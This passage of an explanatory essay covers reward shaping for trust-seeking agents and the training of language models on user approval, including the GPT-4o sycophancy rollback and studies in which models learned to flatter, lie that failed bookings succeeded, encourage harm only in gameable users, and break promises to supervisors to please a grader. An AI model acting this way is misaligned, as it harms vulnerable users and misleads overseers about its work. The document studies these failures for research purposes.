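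How small the bonus must be also depends on things the designer may not know, such as the agent's discount factor γ. The threshold is (1 + γ)/γ for the gain bonus in version A and 3 − γ for the level bonus in version B. A bonus of 2.3 is below both thresholds at γ = 0.5 and above both at γ = 0.9, so a bonus that passed tests with a short-sighted agent can fail once the agent plans further ahead. Booth and colleagues found similar sensitivity when they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the job. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07.

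The amount of task reward an exploit gives up matters just as much. The lapsing adviser gives up all of it. If the adviser instead finds a milder lapse, perhaps a late reply followed by a warm apology, and the lapse and the repair each still earn 0.9, the threshold for the gain bonus falls from 2.11 to 0.21. Training searches for exploits that lose little task reward, and the designer has to set the weight before knowing how small that loss can be.

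There is better evidence for frequent revision. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, and they suggest that trial and error had removed them. All eight research teams that described their process had revised their rewards by trial and error. But the preference for crashing over staying parked survived those revisions. In the grid-world study, participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and revision sometimes made the reward function worse. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

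*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a robot policy on it in simulation, examines the result and rewrites the reward. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most revisions adjusted the weights of existing terms without changing the reward's structure. Some policies scored well through unwanted behavior. One that scratched a simulated patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a set of humanoid-robot tasks, nine of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both researchers on the study, but a robot flailing across a room is hard to mistake for one moving naturally.

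The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated closely with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but weakly on tasks of caring for a person (0.36), where success depends on quantities such as contact force that a video doesn't show. A reviser can correct only the failures that someone notices. Lapse-and-repair would be easy to notice in version A, because the client gets no service. The agreeable adviser in version B would be harder to notice, because it earns a steady task reward and its client reports high trust at every step. The designer would see a problem only if they already knew that candour would have earned twice as much.

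Failures can also appear late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for much of training, until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who had stopped revising the formula before the collapse would have approved it.

Knox recommends keeping the shaping term separate and plotting the task return beside the shaped return, so that a gap between them gives early warning. This works well for a term meant only to speed up learning. But a designer who adds a trust term expects to lose some task return, and cannot tell from the plot whether the loss is a reasonable trade for a better relationship or the result of an exploit.

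## User approval as a reward for language models

Most evidence about robots that seek trust comes from simulation and calculation. There is more evidence from language models, because companies have trained them for years on whether people like their answers, which is close to trust.

### How training on ratings works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. To turn it into an assistant, they train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals determine their scores, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

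In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. People can't compare millions of answers, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose raters prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one 70% of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Developers usually also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the influence reward for game-playing agents. The optimal policy multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.85/β). A model that originally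 agreed 20% of the time would agree 37% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. With a low β, a mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree almost every time.

Approval is a relational reward because it records how a person responds to the model. The same correction may please one reader and annoy another, so the score depends on the reader as well as the answer. Approval differs from trust, which concerns how far a person would depend on the model when something is at stake. A rating is a reaction to one answer, and people often give it before they know whether the advice was any good.

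Approval also differs from a trust bonus, which a designer adds to a separately measured task reward. In most chatbot conversations, nobody measures whether the job was done, so the user's rating serves as the task reward. Approval then defines the optimal policy, so the question of whether it leaves that policy unchanged doesn't apply. The designer also loses a warning sign, because there is no separate task return to plot beside the reward.

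In practice, companies mix several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published behaviour guidelines and whether users like the answer. User approval in such a mix works much more like a shaping term, whose weight someone has to choose.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI changed that mixture in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such sycophancy as single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers.

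In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with the model change over time. It gave a more specific account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

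Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more once w is above 1/4. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore reverse the preferred answer in every conversation of this kind, even with the primary signal unchanged. OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the only measure of that signal's contribution is the company's own estimate, which it called early.

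The offline evaluations done before the release, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation used to approve releases tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

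The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it mostly tested whether users approved of a model that had just been trained to win their approval. The testers' unease was better evidence because it wasn't based on user approval.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to try some models with volunteers first, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results look good.

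### Training on users who can be gamed

The GPT-4o case had many causes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of user feedback alone. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of users simulated by other language models, which also decided how satisfied each user would be. In every round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the best-received ones thumbs up and the worst-received ones thumbs down, and trained the model on those labels. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

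They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | to encourage it |
| Booking help | no mention of a failed booking | to lie that it had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky act | a good short-term experience after doing it | to leave out the drawbacks |
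| Political questions | agreement | to endorse even extreme views |

The model had already been safety-trained, and its answers were almost all unproblematic at first, apart from some advice on risky acts. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Similar training also made larger models of another family, Gemma 2, more harmful.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users gameable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and gave the other users appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the backgrounds contained cues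 other than gullibility.

A calculation with invented rates shows why targeting gameable users raises approval and is hard to notice. Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the other two, who are gameable, approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval in 78.8% of conversations, encouraging everyone earns it in 11.6%, and encouraging only the two gameable users earns it in 80.2%. The targeted policy earns the most approval, but it beats sound advice for everyone by just 1.4 points, so a developer who watched overall satisfaction would see a slight improvement.

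Standard tests did little better. Training on gameable users often did not change the model's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen with real people. The users were programs whose reactions the researchers had partly designed, and Williams and colleagues call the setup for advice on risky acts unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers would be enough to produce the result. That assumption seems plausible for therapy talk and even more so for bookings, where users might reward the model for lying because they can't see the error message.

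### Warmth, flattery and trust

Milder training, such as fine-tuning for warmth, can have a related effect. In the 2025 paper *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models on warmer versions of their answers and compared them with the originals. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks involving factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Training models to be colder did not cause the same decline, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain it.

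This training used examples rather than a reward, so it doesn't show what a reward for warmth would do. Still, the result means that a designer can't assume that changing a model's warmth will leave its accuracy unchanged. The warm models kept their performance on standard capability benchmarks, so here too the usual tests gave little sign of a problem.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether flattery raises trust. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked with a sycophantic model were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

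An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro had 100 people answer questions with the help of either standard ChatGPT or a version built to be sycophantic, and those using the sycophantic version trusted it less. The tasks may explain the difference. Carro's participants could check the answers, but someone asking about a quarrel with a sister can't look up who was right. If so, flattery raises trust most when users are least able to judge how much trust is warranted. Using trust scores from those conversations as a reward would then reward the agent for making users' judgement worse.

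*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines *social reward hacking* as the use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that the AI satisfies short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. The paper's examples of such rewards include longer conversations, more personal disclosure and higher ratings. Of the ways to raise a trust score, this one works by changing the person. Unlike sycophancy, the definition excludes a single flattering remark that harms nobody, but it covers a model that keeps someone talking through guilt or dependence without agreeing with anything they said.

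The definition also requires a judgement about what is good for the user in the long term, which the ratings don't provide. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after a conversation, not their wellbeing over months.

### Aiming at the grader or selected for pleasing

A model might flatter people for two different reasons. Training may have reinforced flattering answers until they became a habit, without the model representing anything about ratings. Or the model may have learned to infer what its grader (a person, a reward model or an automatic test) rewards and to supply it. The behaviour looks the same as long as the grader rewards flattery. When the grader changes, the first model keeps flattering until further training breaks the habit, while the second switches as soon as it can tell what the new grader rewards. How the second model behaves when nobody is grading is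 hard to predict.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards would be a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise the experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, gives an example of this simpler test. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

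The main method changes the belief through training. The researchers generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, all written as if some claim were true. In one set the grader rewards code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, a choice that makes no difference to how the program runs. In the other set the preferences are swapped. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, give both copies ordinary coding tasks, and compute

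rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The documents need to include an opposing authority. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so the shift was about the same whichever party the documents named.

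To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. This result still makes the method less certain for user approval than for automatic grading.

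They then tested four saved copies, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Another experiment replaced the quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it:

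| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. So the documents about a task-minded grader hardly changed its behaviour, while those about an honest grader made it behave well. This improvement is encouraging for this one test, but it is worrying that the good behaviour depended on what the documents said about the grader.

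Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models to reward-hack, and both became more sensitive to the grader than their unmodified counterparts. The average gap on one coding-style feature rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles an attempt to score well.

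In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the same test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

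### Why training might favour reward-seeking

One explanation of the difference is that training acts like natural selection on ways of reasoning. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 60% of the rest. If developers train it only on successes, and each round of training reproduces the mix of successful attempts, the odds of thinking about the grader rise by a factor of 80/60 = 4/3 per round. After 16 rounds, the model thinks about the grader in about half its attempts. But the model is also getting better at the task. If the other attempts succeed just as often after five rounds, the share that involve thinking about the grader levels off at about 4%.

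*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study whether training favors direct skill at a task or reward-seeking, which means guessing what a grader wants. With many kinds of task, direct skill may have to develop separately for each, while reward-seeking can carry over from one to another. More varied training then makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, provided that it starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as the direct skills do. This would be a problem for designers, because varied training is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong habit. But the post describes its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that practice at the task doesn't improve attempts that also consider the grader. A commenter raised the sharper doubt that if pleasing the grader depends on the direct skill anyway, training puts little pressure on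 the model to develop anything more.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which earlier discussion had described only through verbal argument. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the method in several reinforcement learning setups. Such measurements could test arguments like the one drawn from the toy model about varied training.

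Chatbots may please people because training selected for that behavior or because they deliberately pursue high ratings. The evidence so far fits the first explanation better. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning can misrepresent what produces an answer, and this was a small model from 2024. But the strongest evidence of reward-seeking comes from coding tasks with automatic graders, which is weak grounds for explaining GPT-4o's flattery the same way.

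### Better raters and penalties for flattery

If users reward flattery, a developer could use paid raters instead. The model usually has no information about the individual rater who will judge it, so it can learn what works on raters in general but can't target the gullible ones. Raters can still be fooled, though. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

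Williams and colleagues also used another language model as a second judge, to remove harmful conversations from the training data before each update. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding general safety examples helped even less. When these made up as much as three quarters of the training data, the therapy model's harmful behaviour fell only a little, although its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks improved.

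*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) explains this pattern as selection. A penalty removes the misbehaviour that a monitor detects, while any that escapes detection keeps its advantage. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are candid, 10% openly flattering and 1% subtly flattering, and that users approve of 60% of candid answers and 90% of flattering ones. The developer blocks all open flattery and trains on the approved answers that remain. Flattery drops from 11% to under 2% in the first round, so an early test would suggest that the block had worked. But the odds of subtle flattery grow by half in each round, so it makes up 11% of answers after six rounds, as much as both kinds did at the start, and about half after eleven.

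This calculation simplifies real training. A penalty on open flattery might also discourage the subtle kind, since both depend on the same network, and *Fixed or just hidden?* notes that selection on one behaviour can change others. The calculation also assumes that users keep rewarding flattery. Combining the penalty with better ratings would be much more likely to work, because subtle flattery would lose the advantage that makes it spread.

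Developers can also leave a model's written reasoning out of the reward, accepting some loss of performance, so that training is less likely to teach the model to disguise its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues could sometimes read in the late checkpoint's reasoning that it was choosing the grader over the leadership. If training had penalized such sentences, the model might have stopped writing them but still made the same choice.

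### Accuracy, long-term benefit and newer models

Rewarding accuracy addresses the problem more directly, because a flattering falsehood then loses reward even if the user loves it. It works best for questions whose answers someone can check, but much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job, has no such answer. The o3 run also shows that a model can become more sensitive to its grader while learning tasks that computers grade.

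Rewarding traits might fill some of the gap. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar qualities, with broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the core results on a 20-billion-parameter open model. The gains extended to subjects outside the training scenarios and held up better when prompts pushed the model towards a bad persona. Results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. A grader still has to recognise truthfulness in each answer, so the approach moves the difficulty from users to the person or system that scores the trait.

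OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o episode by giving long-term satisfaction more weight. Suppose a candid answer lowers approval by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 once events prove the answer right. With a discount factor of 0.9 per conversation, candour increases total reward only if the proof arrives within six conversations. With a factor of 0.99, the proof can take up to 68. A longer horizon can therefore reward candour that a shorter one would discourage, but it also gives the model more time to gain reward by changing the user. Long-term satisfaction could come from good advice or from dependence. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

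Some evidence suggests that companies can reduce flattery when they measure it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts written to provoke them. That is a large drop on the company's own test, and the kind of result one would hope for once sycophancy could block a release. But the therapy model that encouraged only 2% of its users could have passed a test of this kind, because the behaviour appeared only with users who resembled the gameable ones in training. To find it, a developer would have to look at conversations from the training data and compare the model's answers to a confident user and a dependent one who ask the same thing.

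## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the best policy unchanged

Both trust bonuses in the adviser example failed because they added more to a bad policy's return than to a good one's. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* introduced potential-based shaping, which prevents this by adding the same amount to every policy's return.

### The form and its conditions

The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

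F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the adviser's designer sets Φ(high) = 3 and Φ(low) = 0, with γ = 0.9. Repairing trust then earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and losing trust costs 3. Keeping trust high costs 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 per step. That charge looks perverse in a term meant to encourage trust, but the guarantee depends on it.

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this term exactly when it is optimal without it. Under a few conditions, this holds for any potential, even a poorly chosen one. When γ is below 1, the potential must be bounded. A trust score between 0 and 1 is bounded, but a score with no upper limit might not be. When γ equals 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state with no further rewards and a potential of 0. Final states also need care when γ is below 1, which matters for missions of fixed length. The potential must depend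 only on the state, so a designer who wants to base it on trust has to include trust in the state, as the Beta model's pair (α, β) allows.

The discount factor in the formula matters too. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). That differs from the correct term by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which for the adviser is a level bonus of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This is too small to change the best policy in version B. But with Φ(high) = 30, the level bonus would be 3, above the threshold of 2.1, and always agreeing would become the best policy.

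### Why the terms cancel

Take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, all that remains is

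γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so if the potential is bounded, the first term vanishes and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's policy does not affect its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

For the adviser, starting from high trust, that amount is −3:

| Version and policy | Shaped rewards | Task return | Return with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
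| A: always serve | 0.7 at every step | 10 | 7 |
| A: lapse and repair | −3, then 2.7, repeating | 0 | −3 |
| B: always agree | 0.7 at every step | 10 | 7 |
| B: be candid and repair | 1, then 2.7, repeating | 21.05 | 18.05 |

The last row, for example, is (1 + 0.9 × 2.7) / 0.19 = 18.05. Service still beats lapse-and-repair by 10, and candour still beats agreement by 11.05.

Real training runs stop after a finite time, so the shaping terms leave a small remainder. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to navigate a grid with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99. Since 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, hitting the limit changes the shaping total by at most 4% of the largest potential. They also point out that the shaping terms cancel along every path, regardless of what the agent can see. The guarantee therefore also holds, up to that remainder,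 for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

The potential can change while the agent learns, which is useful when the designer's estimate of trust keeps improving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this, as long as the designer uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Suppose the adviser keeps trust high while the designer raises Φ(high) from 3 to 5. That step earns 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, and every later step of high trust earns −0.5. The discounted total is 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = −3, the same as without the change.

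### The same result from the Bellman equation

Telescoping compares whole policies from a starting state. A second proof compares the actions available in each state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation for these values is

Q*(s, a) = expected [ R + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again within the maximum:

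Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The reward on the right is now R + F, and Q* − Φ has replaced Q* on both sides, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must give the shaped problem's optimal values. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

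In version B, candour at high trust is worth 21.05 and a single agreement followed by candour is worth 19.95. Shaping lowers these values to 18.05 and 16.95. It doesn't change the values at low trust, where the potential is 0.

The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, optimal or not. This matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum. If an agent's shaped return is within 0.5 of the best possible, its task return is within 0.5 of the best possible too.

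### Loops and slopes

Parr motivates the formula by asking for a term that never rewards an agent for going in circles, which is what happened with Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. When γ = 1, the term is the change in potential, so it adds up to zero over any loop that returns the agent to its starting state.

With discounting, the shaping rewards over a loop of L steps sum to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is usually not zero. For the adviser, a lapse followed by a repair gives (0.81 − 1) × 3 = −0.57. Two steps of steady service also begin and end at high trust, and they give the same total, −0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.57. The shaping total depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. If steady service had no shaping penalty, the two totals would differ. Single moves within a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma stresses, because the guarantee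 is only that no policy can raise its return by looping.

Subtracting 3 from both potentials, so that Φ(high) = 0 and Φ(low) = −3, makes the connection with the gain bonus easier to see. The shaping reward is now 0 for steady service, 3 for a repair and −2.7 for a lapse. This is the gain bonus of 3 from the earlier example with a penalty added for losing trust. The penalty is 2.7 because the adviser receives it one step before the bonus, and a reward of 3 at the next step is worth 2.7 now. With the penalty, the return from lapse-and-repair drops from 14.2 back to 0.

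Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested what happens without a penalty for moving away from the goal. They gave their navigating agent a bonus whenever it got closer. The agent could earn a discounted total of about 2.0 from this bonus by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, while the task reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. In 20 runs with such a bonus, no agent learned the task.

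Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, make the hiking comparison exact. They treat states as points in a network, moves as the links between them, and the return as a sum along a path. The potential is then like height, and the shaping term is its slope, or gradient, with a discount factor included. Gravity is a conservative force, which means that the work it does depends only on a path's endpoints. Similarly, Jenner and colleagues prove that a bounded reward gives the same return along every infinite path from a given start exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

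Their work also yields a simple test. Take two different two-step routes with the same start and end, and compare the discounted rewards along them. If they differ, the term is not potential-based. For the adviser, the routes either keep trust high or lose it and regain it:

| Shaping term | high → high → high | high → low → high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain bonus of 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Level bonus of 3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
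| Potential with Φ(high) = 3 | −0.57 | −0.57 |

The gain bonus favours the detour, which is how it encouraged lapses, and the level bonus favours the route that avoids candour. A designer can run this check on a proposed formula before training. In larger problems, a term can pass this check without being potential-based, unless any two moves from the same state can lead on to a common next state.

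### What the converse rules out

People often overstate the second half of the theorem. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adding any term that lacks the potential-based form "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". For each such term, there is at least one environment and task reward where the best policy under the shaped reward is suboptimal for the original task, but the same term may be harmless in other environments.

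Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build the bad case with three states. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where nothing more happens, or go there through s₂. Let Δ be the amount by which the shaping term favours the detour:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

Suppose the task reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 everywhere else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without shaping, and the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. If Δ is negative, the detour is better by |Δ|/2 without shaping, and the direct route is better by |Δ|/2 with it. Shaping can therefore reverse which route is better for any nonzero Δ, however small, because we can always choose a smaller task reward.

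With the gain bonus of 3, and trust high in s₁ and s₃ but low in s₂, Δ = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the direct route gets a task reward of 1.35. The bonus makes the detour worth 2.7, so the agent takes it, damaging trust in order to restore it. If the direct route were worth 5, the same bonus would not change the agent's choice, just as the level bonus of 3 did no harm in version A.

A designer who knows the environment well can therefore use other terms safely. The original proof allowed for every conceivable environment, including ones in which a robot jumps instantly across a room. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out such impossible moves usually doesn't help. As long as the agent might be able to choose among the remaining moves, terms based on bounded potentials are still the only ones guaranteed to be safe for every task reward. The designer also needs to know something about the task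 reward, or about how the agent's actions affect which of the possible moves occur.

The shaping term can also depend on more than the current move. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that adds any bonus the designer chooses, then subtracts all of it before the episode ends, adjusting for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 given at step 3 and removed at step 8 requires a deduction of 1/0.9⁵ = 1.69. A designer could use this method to reward an adviser for regained trust without writing the reward as a difference of potentials. But the agent's total discounted gain from the bonus is still zero, so the method allows more kinds of hints without giving the agent a lasting reason to want trust.

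### Advice that experience can overrule

Although potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, it can still change how the agent finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) worked out what the shaping term does during Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The agent keeps a table of estimates of Q*(s, a), one for each state and action. After every step, it moves the entry for the state and action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

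One learner receives the shaping term as well as the task reward and starts with zeros in its table. A second learner receives only the task reward, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both learners change their entries by exactly the same amounts.

For example, suppose both learners are candid once in version B, with Φ(high) = 3 and entries that move halfway to their targets. The shaped learner receives 4 − 3 = 1, so its entry goes from 0 to 0.5. The other receives 4, so its entry goes from 3 to 3.5. The two entries still differ by 3, as do their entries for agreeing. Most learners choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, so shifting all of those entries by the same amount doesn't change their behaviour.

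A potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects as it learns. Suppose a designer overvalues trust and sets Φ(high) = 5. In the version without shaping rewards, both entries at high trust start at 5. Agreeing once raises the entry for agreement to 5.25, while being candid once lowers the entry for candour to 4.5, because the entries at low trust are still zero. Agreement now looks better, whereas an unshaped learner that started from zeros and tried each action once would already have preferred candour.

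If the misadvised learner keeps trying candour now and then, it finds that trust can be repaired. Once it values agreement at about 10, it learns that low trust is worth about 0.9 × 10 = 9 and candour about 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1, so it switches to candour. A learner that always takes the action that looks best would never find this out and would keep following the bad advice to agree.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function itself, because the agent can then pick the right action by looking only at the next shaped reward. In version B, this means Φ(high) = 21.05 and Φ(low) = 18.95. At high trust, candour then earns 4 + 0.9 × 18.95 − 21.05 = 0, and agreement earns 1 + 0.9 × 21.05 − 21.05 = −1.1. The gap between the two potentials, 2.1, is how much high trust contributes to the task. In version A, where the optimal values are 10 and 9, the gap is 1. A designer who exaggerates this contribution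 because trust seems important may slow the agent down.

Wiewiora's equivalence is exact for learners that store values in a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, which have no separate entry for each state. The quality of the potential still matters for neural networks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials, both guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, on neural-network agents in a grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. Agents learned clearly faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable route than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit.

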